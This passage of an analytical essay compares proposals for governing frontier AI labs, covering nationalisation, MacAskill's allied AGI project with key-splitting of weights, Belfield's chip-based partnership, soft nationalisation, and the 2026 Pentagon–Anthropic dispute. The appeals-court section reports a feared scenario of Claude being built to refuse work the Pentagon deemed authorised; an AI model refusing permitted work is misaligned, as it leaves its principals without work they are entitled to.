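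He also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports, under which regulators could block a model that posed a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. This reading isn't quite fair, since a threshold for blocking a release in advance doesn't make smaller harms legal.

After a reader pointed out that France had paid heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s, Ackerman clarified that the owners "should get nothing". He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national security. Whether that law could support a seizure, and whether the Constitution would allow one without payment, are separate legal questions. Ackerman had been more cautious a year earlier in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence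 Oligarchy*, granting that outright nationalisation under the Act might be impossible. He proposed waiting until the companies needed a bailout and then imposing terms "just pennies shy of confiscatory".

Ackerman's route also fits poorly with his aim of moving power from a handful of owners to the public, because the Act gives power to the president and Ackerman's earlier essay imagines the military running the data centres. The Sanders bill at least has a commission with fixed terms and published votes. Without something similar, Ackerman's plan would result in state control with little democracy.

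He conceded in that earlier essay that his idea had little political support. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, saw more support by June 2026, telling other technology executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", as Lichtenberg reports. By then, Republican strategists were seeing polls in which Trump's own voters had grown more uneasy about AI. But voters who dislike AI companies may not want the government to own them.

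## The case for an allied project whose members share custody of the models

Neither the Sanders bill nor Ackerman's confiscation would give allied countries anything, and events in June 2026 showed how easily Europe could lose the access it had. On 2 June, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, its programme for finding security flaws, to European organisations, and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5. Europe lost that access before the end of June, as Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) recount in a post arguing for a multinational partnership. Washington lifted its export controls on the model on 30 June, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

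An allied project would give each member state the right to use its models and some say over how it trained and released them. In return, each member would contribute money, chips, electricity or staff, and give up any rival project of its own. The leading state would give up some control, but it would share the costs with other members, have a more secure supply of chips and face fewer competitors.

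The difficulty with this bargain is that giving members fuller custody of the models weakens the threat of exclusion, because weights are easy to copy. A member with a full copy can keep using it after breaking the rules, so expulsion deprives it only of the next model. A member that only uses the models over the internet has nothing once it is cut off, which is roughly where Europe stood in June.

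### No single proposal has all three steps

No published proposal seems to combine nationalising the labs, transferring their model intellectual property and giving allies access on condition of membership, so anyone who wants the full version has to put it together from parts.

*Global Public Benefit AI Lab* comes closest on the transfer of intellectual property. Companies would voluntarily contribute staff and know-how to an international lab, and would get a share of its revenue, long-term procurement contracts and access to what it built. No state would take anything over. The proposed initial endowment is at least $15 billion, whereas Anthropic alone may spend up to $567 billion on computing power.

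The philosopher William MacAskill and the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield have worked out the alliance in more detail, but both would leave the companies in private hands. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in that direction in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which would have people around the world buy shares in the private developers. To turn MacAskill's or Belfield's plan into the full version, a government would have to add a takeover of the labs and a clause obliging them to hand over their existing models and methods.

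### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill wrote the plan that Forethought published in January 2026, along with a draft treaty in plain English. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the relevant human experts. He wants one project to have a temporary monopoly on building it, so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling the result.

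Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a further reason for including several governments. Whoever builds AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project's board could become the de facto world government. Company boards are not designed for that job, and a single government might turn authoritarian, whereas a coalition of democracies would include members with a reason to object. The note claims only that this scenario makes a multilateral project more attractive, not that such a project is the best choice overall.

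MacAskill proposes giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leaving the United States to run everything else. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this as the core idea. It should make the plan more acceptable to the US government and less likely to stall in committees.

The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the four English-speaking allies with which it already shares intelligence, and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of those chips, to keep open the possibility of China joining. Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization, and might get a discount on its shares for supplying chip factories. This is a lot to ask of Taiwan, which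 has the strongest bargaining position in the supply chain.

**Other members.** Any country could join by buying shares and accepting the rules, and the draft treaty invites China and the EU by name. Companies could also buy shares, but they would have no votes. The main text would admit any company, but the treaty limits membership to those worth more than $1 trillion. OpenAI, valued at $852 billion in March, would not have qualified.

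The companies would hand over little to the project. It would hire one or more of them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and own the intellectual property in the work they did for it, including the models. The draft has no clause on the weights, code and trade secrets that the companies already possess, and doesn't say whether a contractor would have to license them. A company could therefore keep its old models while building new ones for the project. This gap would matter if the members changed contractors, because the new one would inherit the project's models but not necessarily the methods used to produce them.

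The project would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The founders would invest in proportion to their shares. Other countries would apparently get 10% of the shares for free, so the holders of the other 90% would have to cover the cost. For a $1 trillion run, the United States would pay about $578 billion, the other eight founders would pay $167 billion between them, and later investors would pay the rest.

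Outside the project, members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations only if the project approved and they accepted oversight to check that the model couldn't automate much of AI research. This ban on outside development would still allow very large models for other purposes. The project could change the threshold, and would probably have to lower it over time, because better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

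A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it verifiably stayed below the threshold and didn't attack members, digitally or otherwise. Countries in good standing would share 10% of the profits, half divided equally and half by population. They would also get paid access to some models, trade in AI products and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that broke the terms would lose all AI-related trade. These terms are meant to give states something to lose if they steal the weights or rush a project of their own.

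The treaty is an interim arrangement. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The interim treaty has no clause on how a member could leave.

### One vote, worked through

The plan gives 52% of the shares to the United States, 15% to the other eight founders combined, 10% to countries in good standing, and 23% to later investors. A board would govern the project, with a representative from each country that has made more than 1% of the investment, and votes would be proportional to shares.

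Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, and major ones need two-thirds. In the main text, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty omits this condition, perhaps by accident.

Suppose the project has finished a model and the members vote on whether to release its weights, which counts as a major decision. Suppose also that countries have bought all the shares and that every share carries a vote. The plan doesn't specify how the eight smaller founders divide their 15%, so the table gives them equal parts of just under 1.9% each.

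| In favour of release | Votes | Under the draft treaty | With the founders' condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Fails | Fails |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4% | Fails | Fails |
| The same six, and other countries with 6% | 67.4% | Passes | Passes |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| United States and every non-founder | 85% | Passes | Fails |
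| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

The United States can block the release alone. Without its support, opponents need more than a third of the votes, so even the other eight founders together would need about another 18.4% of the votes from elsewhere. With the founders' condition, however, any four founders could block the release.

The United States has 52% of the vote, so it wins every ordinary decision. The treaty's list of major decisions covers the choice of contractor, limits on the values that the project trains into its AI, deployment, the release of weights, the transfer of intellectual property, membership, enforcement and amendments. The list does not include starting a larger training run, which may be the most important decision for someone who fears superintelligence. The members would have to agree by a two-thirds vote on a policy for scaling up safely,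 and that policy might restrict new runs, but otherwise the United States could start one on its own authority.

The allies would have even less say if some shares don't vote. Companies' shares never do, and the free shares for non-members probably don't either, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. At the start, before anyone had bought the last 23%, the founders might hold the only votes. The United States would then have 52 out of 67, or 78%, and could pass any major decision alone. If countries in good standing could also vote, the US share would fall to 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, which is still just enough to do so.

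MacAskill's summary gives the United States 52% of the votes, so he may intend the total to include shares that nobody can vote. In that case the founders would start with 67% of the total between them, and a major decision would need all nine. A real treaty would have to specify the method of counting, because it would determine whether the United States needed the consent of all the other founders or of none. The allies would be unwise to sign a treaty without the founders' condition, which is their main protection under either method.

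Enforcement is a major decision too, so the United States could also block any penalty against itself.

### Splitting the key to the weights

Votes give members little control over the model if one of them can take it. MacAskill therefore suggests that the project encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the founders, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. He mentions Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, as one way to do this.

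A frontier model is far too large to split conveniently, so the project would encrypt the file with a short key and split the key. In the simplest version, someone draws a straight line on a graph that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then gives two people a different point each from elsewhere on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so neither person learns anything about the key alone, but together they can draw the line and find the key.

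For six founders out of nine, the line becomes a curve:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the key, and a₁ to a₅ are random numbers. The calculation uses whole numbers and keeps only the remainders after division by a large prime. The first founder gets f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Any six values determine the whole curve and therefore s. With only five, every possible key remains equally likely, so extra computing power doesn't help.

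As MacAskill states the rule, six allies could also unlock the model without the United States, which Washington is unlikely to accept. Giving the United States more parts of the key would easily fix this. If it held four parts, each of the other eight founding members held one, and unlocking took nine, then the United States and any five others could unlock the model, but the other eight together would be one part short.

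This arrangement would prevent a thief from opening a copy of the stored file, a founder from leaving with an old model, and a government from opening a finished model after losing the vote. Up to three of the smaller founders could leave or lose their parts without locking out the rest, but nobody could open the file without the American parts.

Splitting the key would do much less to protect a model in use. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and during training the chips create and change them continuously. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Once six founders had agreed to run a model there, whoever controlled the building might be able to copy it unencrypted, and a later vote could not retrieve the copy. Splitting the key also would not stop anyone from extracting a model through its answers, or a contractor's staff from remembering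 how they built it.

Better hardware could narrow this gap. Some chips have secure enclaves, sealed areas that hide data even from the machine's owner, although Belfield notes that these are less common on the most advanced AI chips. He also describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, which would give each party a veto before there were any weights to steal.

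MacAskill adds a cruder safeguard, a kill switch on the project's data centres that the leaders of every founding country could use, mainly in case the United States seizes the data centres after creating AGI. He admits that the United States might refuse, and offers Lukas Finnveden's milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. A kill switch wouldn't help once somebody had moved a copy of the model elsewhere. The draft treaty includes neither the switches nor the split key, although they are the only parts of the plan that would physically restrain the host country.

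### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield gives the allies less formal power. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he considers giving every member a veto, one vote each, or votes weighted by financial contribution, as at the World Bank. He thinks all three risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He considers it more likely that the United States would notify or consult its partners and then decide. The partners could raise objections, negotiate terms before joining, and leave.

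His list of partners includes Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries. He would exclude China because the risk of espionage would be too high.

The companies would do the training. Belfield bases the proposal on the F-35 fighter programme, in which a lead contractor works with subcontractors from several countries, and partners that contribute more get earlier access and more technology. The computers would probably be at one site in the United States, protected by American security agencies. The government would arrange land, permits and electricity, and the companies could profit from the models.

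Belfield describes two ways of sharing the results but doesn't say who would own them. The partnership could run the model centrally and let people in member countries use it over the internet. Or it could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it locally. He compares the second arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Inspectors would check that licence holders did not copy the model or retrain it to do something dangerous. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an agency that copied a model, unlike a power station that diverted fuel, would still have the original to show an inspector.

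The partnership would begin with a pilot and grow one generation of chips at a time, with a new decision every year or two, so members would not have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at the start. If it went well, it would absorb the remaining private and national projects.

#### Chips as the means of enforcement

Belfield would make it hard for private companies to get the chips needed to train frontier models, without banning them from training such models. The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance, and chip makers would later sell the best ones to it first, or even exclusively. After using the chips for training, the partnership could sell or transfer them to licence holders in member countries and move on to the next generation. Companies outside the partnership could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models.

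A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would put similar pressure on states. Only countries that met agreed safety rules could import the most advanced chips in quantity. Belfield suggests that signing it might be a condition for joining the partnership.

The threat works because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state that breaks the rules can't rely on its stockpile for long. Only a handful of firms, all in the United States or friendly countries, control the key steps in making chips. Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from just six companies. Later chips might need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working, and a government could then disable a smuggled batch remotely.

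Smuggling is the obvious weakness. Belfield judged that relatively few chips were getting past American export controls, but $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reportedly reached Chinese buyers, which makes his judgement look optimistic. The certificates would help, but not with chips that people already own. More efficient training would also make controlling chips less effective, as Belfield acknowledges, because his scheme assumes that the best models will continue to need enormous numbers of advanced chips.

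#### The seven criteria

Belfield compares his partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria, where 1 is the best rank.

| Criterion | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people accept the process as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: outsiders can't steal the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: no deployment before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
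| Non-adversarial: no harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: low risk of provoking conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse, especially to gain power | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria, but the ranks are Belfield's own judgements and don't show how far apart the options are. Some of the criteria also overlap, since a rival that feels less threatened is less likely either to race or to attack. The project ranks last on feasibility, and this should count for more than one criterion in seven because the project can't deliver its other benefits if it never starts.

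The allied project ranks well on safety and misuse partly because several governments would take part in decisions, yet Belfield expects the United States to make them. He argues that the United States would have to keep most partners more or less content, or they would leave. This gives real influence to Taiwan and to the Netherlands, home to the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, but much less to a partner that mainly brings money. Belfield thinks the allies might also threaten to build a project without the United States, though he regards that as a distant second best, even for them.

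### How the two designs differ

| | MacAskill | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | The project owns the new models and research; no clause on what companies already have | No owner named; licence holders in member countries may receive weights |
| Control | Weighted votes, with an American majority | The United States decides after consulting |
| Entry | Nine founders; others buy shares and accept the rules | Allied democracies that contribute money, chips, energy or talent |
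| Exit | No withdrawal clause; a new arrangement by 2045 at the latest | Members may leave; no rule on weights they already hold |
| Penalties | Non-members that break the terms lose AI trade; two-thirds of votes needed to enforce the rules | Loss of access to the newest chips |

MacAskill and Belfield propose opposite custody arrangements. Under MacAskill's proposal, each founding member would hold one part of a key, useless without the other parts, so a member that left would take almost nothing with it. Under Belfield's, an ally might hold the actual weights, which would protect it better against the US suddenly changing its mind than a vote it was bound to lose. But that ally could leave with a working model, and the other members could do little except deny it the next model and the chips to train its own.

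Neither plan would give members custody of today's models at the start, so both are slow for an ally worried about losing access next month. Members of MacAskill's project would own no models until it had trained one, and members of Belfield's would have to wait for a pilot.

Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely, because the government would have to pay trillions of dollars or fight the companies in court. He thinks even the partnership he proposes would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, which would concentrate power further and leave less room for different approaches. More partners would also give spies more opportunities, and the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, whereas Aschenbrenner expects a government project to begin by 2028.

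MacAskill calls his plan "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" and regrets that it leaves most of the world's population with little influence. He worries about slow, bad decisions and about the concentration of power, and he isn't sure the project would be better than well-regulated private development. He has become more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own improvement only modestly, and that companies will make their models safe because customers want safe models. If he is right about both, there is much less reason to give one project a monopoly. Forethought doesn't currently plan to take the work further.

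## The case for leaving the companies in private hands

MacAskill's doubts about his own plan are a reason to look again at the present arrangement, in which private companies own the labs. People defend this arrangement for different reasons. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers in AI governance, expect the American government to get the control it wants without owning anything. Free-market think tanks believe that state ownership would slow AI down and make officials too powerful. Nick Bostrom prefers private companies partly because foreigners can buy shares in them.

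### Control without ownership

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke describe many ways a government can increase its control over a company without taking it over completely. They predict that officials will choose measures that are legally and politically feasible and seem strong enough for the current security worry, then add stronger ones as AI becomes more capable. They are not recommending this.

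They list thirteen sets of "policy levers", most of which run from mild to severe.

| Area | Mild version | Severe version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Data on key metrics and incidents | Officials permanently stationed in labs |
| Management | Advisory roles for officials | Government choice of executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of lab teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Ban on training above a threshold |
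| Customers | A list of major customers | Government as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports on use and misuse | Government decision on every use |
| Computing power | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of major clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Conscription of researchers |
| Research | Classification of some work | State ownership of intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Compulsory outside audits |
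| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal off switch |
| Shares | A stake of 10–25% | Purchase of the whole company |
| Profits and tax | Limits on moving profits abroad | A cap on investors' returns |

Several entries in the last column amount to nationalisation. A reader of the essay raised the opposite problem, that ordinary oversight shouldn't be called nationalisation and that people who would accept monitoring might oppose it under that name. Cheng and Katzke largely agreed. Their theory is also hard to refute because it covers everything from incident reports to conscription. Its testable claim is that officials will almost always be satisfied with something less than ownership.

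They expect this for several reasons. American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead and would worry about losing it. Some frontier labs belong to companies worth over $1 trillion and are closely tied to the rest of the business. A thorough takeover might also have to include Nvidia, which was worth $3 trillion when they wrote. The government could also meet its security goals more cheaply in other ways.

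The cost argument is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which a government could take over without breaking up Google. More importantly, all these reasons depend on officials seeing AI as a valuable industry. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the next war would probably not be deterred by falling share prices.

Cheng and Katzke allow for this in their scenarios. In one, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of researchers, and the US government restricts where key staff can work and travel. In another, set in 2029, Chinese drone swarms alarm the government, which puts its own representatives on the labs' boards. But in 2035 a biotech start-up builds an AI system that can design viruses to target particular ethnic groups, and the government buys the company, moves its staff into a federal agency and bans similar private research. So they expect the government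 to take over a company if the danger is great enough, although a start-up would be far easier to buy than a frontier lab.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The events of 2026 first seriously tested their prediction. Anthropic already supplied Claude for classified work. It had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

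The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the law Ackerman would use for his confiscation. Claw Times, summarising an article in The Atlantic, describes this as a threat to make Anthropic hand over its technology on the government's terms. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. That label is hard to reconcile with the earlier threat, because it implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep when the threat had implied the military needed it.

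On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave existing users six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

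Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and struck them down on 27 August. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them and had no "articulable basis to believe" it would sabotage its own model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors.

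The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two courts disagreed about the company's likely behaviour as well as the law. The question was whether Anthropic's open refusal of two uses of Claude gave the Pentagon good reason to fear that it would interfere with others.

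Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

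For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. OpenAI agreed to be a replacement supplier within hours of the February announcement. But the Pentagon had asked for Claude without Anthropic's two restrictions, and it did not get that. Anthropic still owns its models and sets its own terms, although it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

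Part of the Pentagon apparently wanted to keep working with Anthropic. In early June, reports suggested that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic had engineers working inside the agency. The government was getting valuable military work from Anthropic by agreement while it fought the company in court.

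### Early access and the Fable 5 restriction

The White House withdrew a draft executive order on frontier models in late May and issued a slightly different one in June. The June order set up the voluntary 30-day route for early access, with classified tests and confidentiality rules. It explicitly avoided a licensing system, so it gave officials no power to refuse a release. The gain was fairly modest, because five companies had already agreed to let a centre in the Commerce Department test their models.

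The arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks. The Cairo Review reports that several executives now believe officials expect early access and constant consultation around major launches. A lab that needs federal contracts, chips and power connections has good reason to treat such requests as instructions.

The temporary restriction on Claude Fable 5 showed that the government could hold back a model without a licensing system. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly warned officials about a possible weakness in the model's safeguards. Amazon was an awkward source of this warning because it has invested in Anthropic and also sells competing models. The government got the restriction without giving any public evidence or details, even though Anthropic had judged the model ready for the public.

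But the government still had no agreed procedure for the next case. The Cairo Review says cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the process. It warns that such interventions could push foreign users towards Chinese open-weight models, which Washington can't switch off.

In these disputes, officials were much better at blocking a lab than at compelling it. They could exclude Claude or delay a release, but they couldn't make Anthropic supply a model on their terms. This supports Cheng and Katzke's view if the state's main aim is to prevent dangerous releases. It is less reassuring for someone like Aschenbrenner, who wants the labs to build what the military needs.

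The Cairo Review predicts that control will tighten in stages. Governments would first demand information, then require permission for some training and releases, and then bring labs into classified programmes. Outright nationalisation would become a serious option only if all these steps failed or a crisis occurred. One possible trigger is a model with alarming abilities in hacking or biology. Mythos nearly fit that description, and Washington responded with voluntary testing and a temporary restriction, roughly as Cheng and Katzke would have predicted.

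### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed more formal powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the mildest in that respect. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, a power the June order avoided. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits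 on how fast capabilities grow.

These powers would settle who may hold back a model, a question the Fable 5 episode left open. None of the proposals is law, and any that members have introduced will lapse with the current Congress in January. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and by then the labs would probably have released several new generations of models.

Bostrom thinks ordinary rule-making would be too slow if AI improved very quickly. He suggests regular meetings between a company and a government task force, or officials stationed inside the company, so that somebody can decide as events unfold. That would be faster but would also bring back much of the discretion that made the Fable 5 restriction controversial.

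### How China steers its labs

Beijing has more power over private companies than Washington does, yet it has not taken over its leading labs. It can influence them through model registration, data rules, security reviews, government purchasing, access to computing power and Communist Party channels. The Cairo Review argues that seizing a lab would therefore add little, and might drive away the engineers and slow the experiments that make the lab useful. State-owned companies can build large computing platforms and bring private labs into national projects while the labs remain formally independent.

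Sometimes the state also buys a stake. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, writes in The Wire China that a national AI fund, launched in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), was reportedly completing talks to invest in DeepSeek. She thinks the aim is to coordinate DeepSeek with the rest of China's AI industry. DeepSeek has reportedly adapted its V4 models to Huawei's chips, which gives developers who use those models a reason to buy the chips too. Alibaba similarly invests in AI start-ups partly through credits for its own cloud service.

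According to The Cairo Review, Beijing might consider a formal takeover if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, or if war over Taiwan seemed close. An American breakthrough or Chinese labs' dependence on foreign data centres could also lead it to consider one. Even then, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing and a stronger party presence.

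China's experience supports the claim that a state can direct a lab without owning it. But an American president can't copy all of China's methods, because a company in the United States can go to court and win, as Anthropic did in San Francisco. It is also unclear whether state direction can produce the world's best models. Chinese labs are some months behind, though a shortage of chips may explain much of that.

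### Favouritism, slower discovery and control of information

Three American free-market think tanks, the R Street Institute, the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, believe that public ownership would do harm. They also dislike much of what Cheng and Katzke call soft nationalisation.

Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in Cato's *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, share Schneier and Nathan Sanders's fear that a government shareholder would be a lenient regulator. They also warn that procurement officials might favour products from companies the government partly owned. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* adds that the state would also be the labs' customer, subsidiser and military partner, until nobody could tell public decisions from private ones. R Street cites U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used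 its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

The objection that officials may favour companies the public partly owns is strongest against deals with individual companies. The Sanders bill would take half of every large AI company, so officials would have less reason to favour one over another. They would still have a reason to favour these companies over smaller competitors in which the public owned nothing.

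The think tanks also argue that officials are bad at predicting which technologies will succeed. Huddleston and DeHaven compare AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996, and recall a 1998 headline about Yahoo winning the search wars. If the government had backed Yahoo, it would have chosen the wrong company. This is a good argument against merging the labs into one project, but a weaker one against small passive stakes in all of them. The comparison with the early internet is also limited because training a frontier model costs far more than starting a search engine did, so fewer newcomers can try.

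R Street cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American air routes and fares, as evidence of how officials protect established companies. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to help reform the board, concluded that abolishing it was the only effective way to help passengers. R Street also complains that Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage. Both examples involve government regulating companies it does not own, so they count more against Schiff's approval system than against Senator Sanders's fund.

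David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worries most about power over information. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that has already begun. Sacks fears that a government AI could rewrite history, monitor Americans and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. Huddleston and DeHaven also worry about privacy, since a government stake might give officials access to user data they couldn't otherwise obtain.

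A private company could also slant what its model tells people, and competition only partly protects against this because there are few frontier labs to choose from. But a company can't prosecute its critics or withhold their pensions, as a government can. Sacks is right that combining these powers with control of a widely used AI would be worse than either alone.

Huddleston and DeHaven use the Anthropic dispute as an example of what officials can already do. They point out that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and chosen another supplier, and they ask what would have happened if the government had also been a major shareholder. There would probably have been no lawsuit, because government-appointed directors could have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's independence allowed it to refuse, sue and make officials defend their reasons before a judge. This is the best evidence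 from 2026 for private ownership if one distrusts the government, but people who think elected leaders should decide how the military uses AI will see it as evidence against it.

### Bostrom's "open global investment"

The think tanks are mostly concerned with Americans. Bostrom starts from the fact that an American takeover would leave out about 96% of the world's population. He presents his model as an improved version of what already exists, and does not claim much certainty that it is the best choice. It has five parts:

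1. People, investment funds and governments around the world can buy shares in the company or companies developing AGI.
2. The host government makes it hard for itself to seize them, through public pledges, laws or treaties. The companies can also keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad.
3. The companies adopt stricter internal governance, for example boards that meet more often and have their own resources for oversight.
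4. The host government sets rules for safe development, or enters a partnership with the companies.
5. States add international agreements where these are useful and feasible.

The model can accommodate several competing companies or a single one with official backing. In Bostrom's illustration of a single "AGI Corp", anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while shares with ten or a thousand votes each might be reserved for countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Foreign investors, even those from rival powers, would be welcome, with investors from any one country perhaps limited to a combined 20% of the company.

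He thinks this would be quicker to arrange than MacAskill's allied project, because company law already exists and nobody has to negotiate a treaty first. Private investors would provide most of the money. The labs would be more likely to cooperate, and rich and powerful people in many countries would have a personal interest in protecting the company. Rival states might also feel a little less pressure to race or to sabotage the leader if they owned part of it.

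Bostrom also argues that shareholders would have better legal protection than members of an allied project. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, which leaves foreign partners without a remedy in American courts. But the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, including from foreign shareholders.

But a government could still take a lab if it paid compensation, and foreign shareholders would then lose their votes. Owning shares doesn't guarantee access to models either. Europeans lost access to Mythos 5 in June even though they could already buy shares in Amazon and Alphabet, which have both invested in Anthropic. Bostrom accepts that the host government might restrict sales abroad, but replies that foreign investors would at least share in the profits.

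To show that they would share more widely than under an American takeover, he uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Suppose that Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, own the project in equal parts and nobody else owns any of it. The formula is

G = 1 − 2B

where B is the area under a curve that plots people from poorest to richest against their combined share of the total. Here the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line, so B is half of 0.042, or 0.021, and G is about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the figure for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

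MacAskill's project would do better still on this measure. His nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population. If everyone else received 10% of the profits by population, and the founders divided the rest in the proportions he proposes, the coefficient would be about 0.83. This estimate leaves out later investors and assumes that each country divides its share equally among its people. Bostrom's claim that his proposal is fairer therefore holds against a purely American project but not against this allied one. The advantages he claims in speed and funding are more convincing.

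The Anthropic dispute has made the second part of Bostrom's model harder to achieve. Through the supply chain designation, the government hurt the company's business as it prepared to go public, without taking any of its property. Foreign investors now have to consider that risk as well as the risk of seizure. Bostrom had warned of "de facto expropriation", and the more Washington relies on soft nationalisation, the less his legal assurances are worth to these investors.

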